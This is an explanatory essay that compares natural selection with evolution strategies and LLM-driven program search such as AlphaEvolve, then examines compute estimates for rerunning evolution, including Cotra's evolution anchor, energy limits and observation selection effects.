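Organisms received extra processing time if they performed any of nine logic functions on numbers from their environment. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they match. The organisms' only logic instruction was NAND, and EQU takes at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement. Organisms received larger rewards for harder functions, and performing EQU multiplied an organism's speed by 32.

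EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In the population the team traced in detail, 111 mutational steps led from the ancestor to the first organism that performed EQU. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 did not change it and 18 lowered it. One harmful mutation just before the last step cut fitness by more than half, but EQU depended on it.

The team then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, even though they went through about 21 million genotypes on average, compared with 12 million in the earlier runs. When the team removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, EQU could still evolve, so no particular one of those functions was essential.

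This is good evidence that the number of trials poorly predicts success when the intermediate stages bring no advantage. The same effect appears in the *Hamlet* line when only complete blocks earn credit, but here nobody specified which instructions the programs should use to perform the task.

Ewert, Dembski and Marks objected in 2009 that the experimenters had supplied the series of rewards that led up to EQU. They had, so the figure of 23 out of 50 is not evidence of how often nature provides such a series. But the experiment was designed to test whether selection can build a complex function when simpler ones are useful, and the comparison with the second set of populations showed that it can.

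### How an evolution strategy estimates a slope

Genetic algorithms have given evolution a reputation as a method that doesn't use gradients. Grimmer attributes this reputation to engineers mostly using evolutionary methods when they can't calculate a gradient. Evolution strategies, which work on lists of numbers such as the weights of a neural network, estimate the gradient from the scores of random variants.

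Let μ be the current list of d parameters and f the score. The program draws a list v of d random numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and scores the variant μ + σv, where σ sets the size of the change. If σ is small,

f(μ + σv) ≈ f(μ) + σg·v

where g is the gradient. Now multiply both sides by v and average over many draws. The first term disappears because v averages zero. The second becomes σg, because the components of v are independent with a variance of 1. Dividing by σ gives the gradient, so with N variants the estimate is

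ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) Σ f(μ + σvᵢ)vᵢ

For example, suppose the score is 3x + y, so the true gradient is (3, 1), and the program starts from (0, 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the random numbers be 1 or −1. The draw (1, −1) changes the score by 2σ and contributes (2, −2) to the estimate. The draw (1, 1) changes it by 4σ and contributes (4, 4). The average of the two contributions is (3, 1), which equals the true gradient.

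*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for functions with jumps or kinks, as the gradient of a smoothed score. The smoothed score is the average of f over all variants around μ. Apart from a constant, this gradient is the step in Lande's equation when all traits vary equally and independently.

Unlike natural selection, an evolution strategy discards all its variants after moving the parent by a weighted average of their N changes. This is closer to mixing the genes of a whole population than to keeping the fittest individual.

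### Noise and cost

The two-parameter example worked because there were as many draws as parameters. With more parameters, most of each random change is not along the gradient. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate how much in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They rescale the scores in each generation to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each variant's weight then equals u, its component along the gradient, if the score is close to linear.

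Along the gradient, the average of u × u is 1, so the update moves the parent by the step size α. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the update is an average of N random numbers with a variance of 1, so its typical size is α/√N. By Pythagoras, the total sideways movement is

α√((d − 1)/N)

The table gives the sideways movement for each unit of progress along the slope:

| Parameters | 30 variants | 1,048,576 variants |
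|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 183 | 0.98 |
| 7 billion | 15,000 | 82 |

Keeping the same accuracy requires the number of variants to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion variants for the noise to be as small as the signal.

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, works backwards from the error to calculate the slope for every parameter at once. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as running the network forwards, so computing one gradient takes roughly as many operations as three forward passes, regardless of the number of parameters. An evolution strategy with 30 variants needs 30 forward passes on the same data, about ten times as much computation, and gives a far noisier estimate of the gradient.

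Evolution strategies have compensating advantages. Sarkar and colleagues point out that these methods work when the score isn't differentiable, and that parallel machines need to exchange only one number per variant instead of a whole gradient. The methods also don't need the memory that backpropagation uses to store intermediate results.

Evolution strategies resemble reinforcement learning more closely. Backpropagation cannot directly calculate a gradient for the reward given to a finished answer, so policy gradient methods also estimate one from random trials, though they vary the model's choices instead of its parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites an older analysis which found that the complexity of exploring parameters grows with the square of their number, while the complexity of exploring actions depends on the number of action dimensions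 and the length of the task. This was the main theoretical reason to expect evolution strategies to fail on large models.

### From game players to language models

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games and simulated robots. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores. The speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of cores, but it differs from the speed-up gained by enlarging a population because the same trials were divided among more cores.

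Later accounts differ on the population size. Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440, while Qiu and colleagues say that this and other early work used 10,000 or more. The first figure may be the number of processors rather than variants. The networks had at most a few million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues then applied the method to all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion, using only 30 variants per generation. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods:

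| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy beat the reinforcement learning methods on all seven models tested, by 2 to 28 percentage points. It used the same settings throughout, while those methods were tuned separately for each model. This is strong evidence that evolution strategies can work at this scale, but the tests covered only one kind of puzzle, so they don't show that the approach is better in general.

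Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with EGGROLL, a method that builds each random change to a weight matrix from two short lists of numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. EGGROLL speeds up training about a hundredfold for models with billions of parameters and large populations. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that this method adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at that width, assuming the score is locally linear. Their own version needs one evaluation per random direction instead of two. In the same training time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests and significantly worse in none.

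Sarkar's team also trained a small language model from scratch, using populations of up to 1,048,576 and only whole-number arithmetic. It reached 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. The result shows that training from scratch is possible this way, but it isn't a fair comparison of evolution with backpropagation, because the two models had different designs and the second was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent rather than a stronger method such as Adam.

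### Why 30 variants can be enough

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that applying evolution strategies directly to language models is ineffective and unstable, because nearly every random change is almost at right angles to the useful direction and the useless movement accumulates over many steps. It proposes searching a much smaller space of promising directions instead.

The geometry is right, and Dailey and colleagues arrive at the same ratio of 15,000 to 1. But they also found that the model improved steadily under these conditions. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown for 500 generations of 30 variants. Each variant attempted 800 problems, so a run had 15,000 trials and 12 million answers. The parent improved even when all 30 variants scored worse than it did, which was the case for most of a run.

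This happens because, with the team's settings, each variant is about 84 units from the parent, while the update moves the parent only 7.6 units. When a landscape curves downwards, the average damage grows with the square of the distance, so the updated parent has about 1/120 as much damage as a typical variant. The variants are all too far away to be good models, but the less bad ones still indicate which direction is uphill.

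Smaller changes produced some variants that beat their parent, but training was slower because the differences in score were too small to distinguish from noise. Moving a short distance towards only the best variant also worked, though less well than averaging all 30.

Sideways movement does little harm if most directions hardly affect the score. If only 1,000 of the 7 billion directions matter, for example, the harmful part of the noise with 30 variants is 5.8 times the signal instead of 15,000 times. In tests on Sudoku, the gain per update levelled off at around 30 variants, which suggests that roughly this pattern holds in models that have already been trained.

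Noise also partly cancels over successive updates, while progress adds up. If the slope kept the same direction for 500 updates, the ratio of noise to progress would fall from 15,000 to about 700.

The population size a search needs isn't always thirty. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested populations of 8 to 64 variants on school maths problems. The smallest model, which had half a billion parameters, got worse late in training with 8 or 16 variants but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did about equally well with 16, 32 or 64. Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch needs large populations. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine how many trials a search needs, and results from adjusting a trained model can't be applied to training one from scratch.

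A biological population couldn't do exactly this. If all the offspring of an asexual organism were less fit than their parent, the next generation would be worse, because nothing in nature averages the offspring and returns to a point near the parent. Recombination comes closest, because it can separate useful mutations from the harmful ones that arose with them.

### When a language model proposes the changes

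In all these methods, the changes are random. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps the population and the selection but replaces random mutation with a language model. It works on the text of computer programs:

1. The system picks some earlier programs from a database and shows them to the language model with their scores.
2. The language model suggests a change to the code.
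3. An automatic test runs the new program and scores it.
4. The system stores promising programs in the database for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method before that, from 1969, needed 49.

This isn't blind search as defined at the start, because the changes depend partly on what is likely to help. The language model was trained on a vast amount of human code and mathematics, and its input shows which earlier attempts did well. Selection still contributes. When DeepMind's team switched off the evolutionary part and kept asking for improvements to the same starting program, the results were worse.

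To see how much the source of the changes matters, we can start with blind search on programs. Stimpson also measured what fraction of all possible programs sort correctly, so we can compare evolution with drawing programs at random. The table gives the median number of programs needed:

| Statements available | Evolution | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made loop, 2 variables | 4,840 | 530 |
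| Ready-made loop, 20 variables | 212,000 | 328,000 |
| Simple statements only, 2 variables | 699,000 | 21 million |

Random search needs fewer trials than evolution on the easiest version, but evolution needs only about a thirtieth as many as random search on the hardest. Stimpson found that the number of generations rose roughly with the square root of the rarity of working programs, so evolution's advantage over random search grows as solutions get rarer.

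Larger populations gave mixed results. On one of the harder versions, using 64 times as many programs per generation cut the number of generations only sixfold, so the total number of trials rose more than tenfold.

A current language model would almost certainly write a working sorting program on its first attempt, because its training data contain thousands of them. Its count would be 1, compared with 699,000 for blind evolution. That count reflects what the model learned in training, and is almost no guide to how hard it is to find a sorting program by search.

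The same caution applies to the published counts. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system from 2023, used around a million suggestions from a language model to find its best-known result, a large set of points with no three in a line. DeepMind says AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. Later in 2025, Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles in a square after only 150 suggestions.

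The developers reported these figures themselves, and for different problems, so the figures don't measure a trend precisely. They do suggest that better proposals can replace a great many trials. But each proposal takes far more computation than flipping a digit, and the counts leave out the language model's training and the human work it learned from. AlphaEvolve's thousands of trials are therefore not directly comparable with the billions of cells behind one accepted change in Lenski's flasks, because the trials cover only the last stage of a search and the cells cover a whole one.

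## Converting the search into computer operations

A count of trials can't show which of two searches used more computation, because some trials take far more than others. AI developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Several people have converted animal evolution into FLOP, usually by adding up the operations needed to simulate every nervous system that ever existed.

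### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report on when developers could afford to train AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. To guess how much computation this would take, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation:

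1. Animals split from other life about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any time. She uses 10²¹.
3. Each worm's nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s, so together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s.
4. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Today's 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, almost as much as the nematodes. But large human populations are very recent, so Cotra treats the average animal as a nematode.

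The 10⁴ FLOP/s is a guess, but per connection it roughly matches her figure for humans. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons with about 7,000 connections, which gives 1.4 FLOP/s per connection. A human brain with 100 trillion connections comes to 10 FLOP/s per connection. Using the human rate for worms would raise the total only sevenfold. But the human figure is itself very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites published estimates for the brain ranging from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

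### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons. They give each of 10¹⁹ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly and multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. They then ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of this in one year. The answer depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
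|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments per neuron | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The paper gives a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end agrees with the paper's inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴. The error matters for the paper's argument that even a century of Moore's law would not make computers fast enough. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and speeds were rising tenfold every 6.7 years, which would give about 10³¹ FLOP/s after a century. That would just reach the low end of the printed range, but it is a thousand times too slow for the corrected one, which supports the paper's argument.

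Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom's range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ is in operations per second, sustained for a year. Multiplying their range by the 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives a total of about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Cotra's estimate is therefore in the lower part of their range, although people who compare the original figures directly often conclude that it is near the top.

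Shulman and Bostrom's total with very simple neurons is about 3,000 times Cotra's, because they assume about 30 times as many neurons, 30 times as many operations per neuron, and three times as many seconds. They deliberately use a high neuron count, and say that most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons.

### Limits from energy

Computation takes energy, so the energy available to life limits how much computing it can have done. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of the Earth's surface, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, enough for about 10⁵⁴ erasures in a billion years.

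Ege Erdil lowered this limit from 10⁵⁴ to 10⁴⁵ FLOP. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he assumed that each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, then divided by another 10,000 to 100,000 because physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit, and by a further 100 to 1,000 because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution. These reductions are matters of judgement, unlike the physical limit of 10⁵⁴ FLOP.

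Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the computing efficiency of a human, reasonably assuming that the average joule reaching the Earth does less computing than a joule spent in a person. They give upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy use and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body's. Their best guesses are lower, at 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

These bounds look too low for the method. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy would give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about 3 million times their higher bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰, which would take only 300 years' worth of energy. Either they discounted nearly all of the energy or left out nearly all of the years, and the written report doesn't explain which. It's safer not to use either figure as an upper bound.

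We can get a better upper limit from the energy that living things capture. Life fixes about 250 gigatonnes of carbon a year, and each gram stores roughly 40,000 joules, so the total is 10²² joules a year, or 10³¹ in a billion years. If all that energy had powered nervous systems as efficient as ours, they would have performed 5 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP would need one five-thousandth of that energy. That share seems plausible, because plants and microbes use most of the energy and animals use only part of their share on neurons.

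The values in the two most detailed rows of the table are above this ceiling. They can still be correct estimates of what a simulation would require because, as Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

### Simulating the surroundings

Sempere objects that neurons respond to what happens around them, so a program that reruns evolution has to simulate the world too. A program that learns to play Go, for example, needs a board as well as a network. He doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be, and thinks Cotra's figure could be off by many orders of magnitude.

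Sempere's own examples are the video game Minecraft and a model of the Earth's atmosphere. Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running it throughout evolution would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running the atmosphere model would add 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to the 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems. But one copy of Minecraft can't provide a world for 10²¹ worms. If each worm needed its own copy, the environment would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, 50 million times as much as the nervous systems.

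One reply is that animals can share a world. If we allow as much computation for the world as for the neurons, each ten-by-ten-metre plot of the Earth's surface gets 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, as much as four copies of Minecraft use. This is probably enough for large animals. But the plot would also contain 200 million worms, leaving only 10⁴ FLOP/s for the surroundings of each. Whether the environment takes most of the computation therefore depends on whether the worms need realistic surroundings.

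Cotra expected the AI system to need more computation than its environment. She noted that programs that play video games already use about as much computation as the games do, and that larger programs would probably play better. This is a good argument about training AI, where developers choose the environment, but it is weaker for an estimate meant to cover everything evolution had available.

Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that copying nature closely would be the best way to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly and set gradually harder tests. They consider using robots to avoid simulating physics, but robots operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution could take millions of years.

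### The cost of a test and the size of a search

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger meanderingmoose, makes the more basic objection that neural operations are steps of learning within a lifetime and affect evolution only through an animal's survival and reproduction, as digestion does. The post concludes that we should count everything that affects fitness, down to the atoms.

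Assuming 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, and one operation per atom per second gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The post gives 10⁷⁰ because of an arithmetical error. The factor of 10⁶ is arbitrary, and one operation per second is far too few for an atom that interacts with its neighbours.

The post is right that neurons have no special place in natural selection, but counting atoms doesn't measure the search any better. Both counts measure the computation needed to test organisms by simulating them. If every worm had twice as many neurons, Cotra's total would double, even with the same number of mutations.

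A worm that lives for 12 days performs about 10¹⁰ FLOP, and a person performs about 10²⁴ in 32 years. The same 10⁴¹ FLOP could therefore come from 10³¹ trials with worms or 10¹⁷ with people. Using this total also means counting all trials as equally useful, although an asexual population that is a thousand times larger may adapt less than twice as fast.

The choice of what to simulate changes the total enormously:

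| What the count includes | Basis | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One line of ancestors since the first apes | one brain at a time, 25 million years | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| Ape populations on the human line | 10 million brains at a time | 8 × 10³⁶ |
| All animals | Cotra's worms | 10⁴¹ |
| All cells, copying DNA only | 5 million letters per cell | 5 × 10⁴⁵ to 5 × 10⁴⁶ |
| All cells, building proteins | 10⁹ amino acids per cell | 10⁴⁸ to 10⁴⁹ |

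The first two rows assume every ape had a human brain, so they overestimate the computation for that period, but they leave out all earlier ancestors. The last two rows are based on the 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells that have ever lived and count one operation per letter or amino acid, which is very few for simulating a cell.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an engineer might also be able to test an organism's competence well with far fewer operations than simulating its whole life would take. They think that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but say that "for aught we know" this could be 5, 10 or 25. That range is too wide for their calculation to show whether evolving intelligence on a computer will ever be practical, and they doubt that the reduction would be large enough.

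### Comparison with trained AI systems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, summarises Cotra's anchors and the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
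| As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all of these were too low.

Real training runs are far smaller. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without giving a figure. Ahuja and Schmidt remark that Cotra's worms perform that much computation in about two seconds. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, puts the growth in training compute at 3.6 times a year. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that pace gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, though this is not an estimate for any actual model. The evolution anchor would still be 50 trillion times larger.

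Systems trained with far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP can still do a great deal. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

This is consistent with Cotra's calculation, because she used the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound and the solution was found far below it. It is evidence against treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as the likely requirement. The gap also leaves little reason to rerun evolution directly. At around 10¹² FLOP per joule, roughly what current AI chips achieve, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take all the energy the Earth receives from the sun in 25,000 years.

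Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced, so the gap does not show that AI training is 50 trillion times as efficient as natural selection.

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050, which now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Better methods made each operation about three times as useful every year, while she had expected a gain of about 30 per cent. Putting updated growth figures into a later version of her model moves the forecast to 2030. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. The article gives that anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but this is Erdil's figure, and Cotra's was 10⁴¹.

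### Would the same search succeed again?

To use 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper bound, we have to assume that a search of that size would probably produce intelligence again. We can't infer this from our own existence, because every intelligent species finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, and Shulman and Bostrom examine it under two rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence.

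Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand people exist, each in a numbered room. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. If you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, the smaller group becomes 100 times as likely as the larger. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, your existence favours the larger group by 100 to 1 before you see your room number. The two effects cancel, so finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms leaves both groups equally likely.

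Under self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more observers like us if it did. If the alternative is that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, hardly any fossil evidence could outweigh that evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data. The rule also implies that anyone who gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that they exist.

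Under self-sampling, our existence isn't evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, but other evidence can help. Octopuses learn, remember and use tools, although our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately from us. Our existence didn't require these animals to be intelligent, so the selection effect can't explain their intelligence.

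In slides on the same question, Shulman lists three ways to read this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such a worm, the step from crow or octopus to human may be very hard, or the worm may have had an unusually lucky brain design that was easy to extend. Animal intelligence is therefore good evidence that the middle of the path was easy, but we can infer little from it about the first neurons or the last step to humans.

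#### What the timing shows

Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Of the planets that complete them within a habitable period T, a fraction (t/T)ⁿ do so by time t. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of these planets would finish as early as ours did, and with 20 steps about 1 per cent would. There were therefore probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that at most one of them happened in the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

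We can't tell from the timing how hard the steps were. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks that someone must pick within an hour. If we hear only about successes, a lock that normally takes 100 hours and one that normally takes a million years will both seem to have taken a fraction of an hour.

#### How large the correction might be

Erdil tried to quantify the effect with a model of Hanson's in which about one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that spreads through space. Multiplying 10⁴¹ FLOP by 10²⁰ planets gives 10⁶¹ FLOP, which overstates the correction because each planet has to start from the beginning, while a longer search on one planet keeps the steps it has completed. If the chance of success grows as tⁿ, raising it from 10⁻²⁰ to near certainty takes a search 10^(20/n) times as long. That is about 5 million times as long with three hard steps, 2,000 with six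 and 50 with twelve. With six steps, the bound rises to about 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. That conclusion depends heavily on Hanson's model, and the model's figure of one in 10²⁰ was not measured. If success is much rarer, or if it depends on a single improbable event, the correction could be far larger.

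Erdil also argued that no correction may be needed, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, and a hard step is unlikely in so short a time. This argument applies only to an estimate that starts with an ape's brain. An estimate that starts with the first neurons would also have to account for any luck involved in producing that brain.

Engineers may be able to avoid some of that luck, because they already know what neurons do and can copy a feature of the brain without waiting for it to evolve again. The selection effect therefore weakens 10⁴¹ less as a bound on what engineers need than as a bound on blind search. The success of trained AI systems also supports 10⁴¹ as a bound for engineers, and the selection effect doesn't apply to this evidence because we would exist whether or not language models worked. But those systems learned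 from human writing, so their success doesn't show that a blind search starting from the first neurons would succeed again with the same amount of computation.
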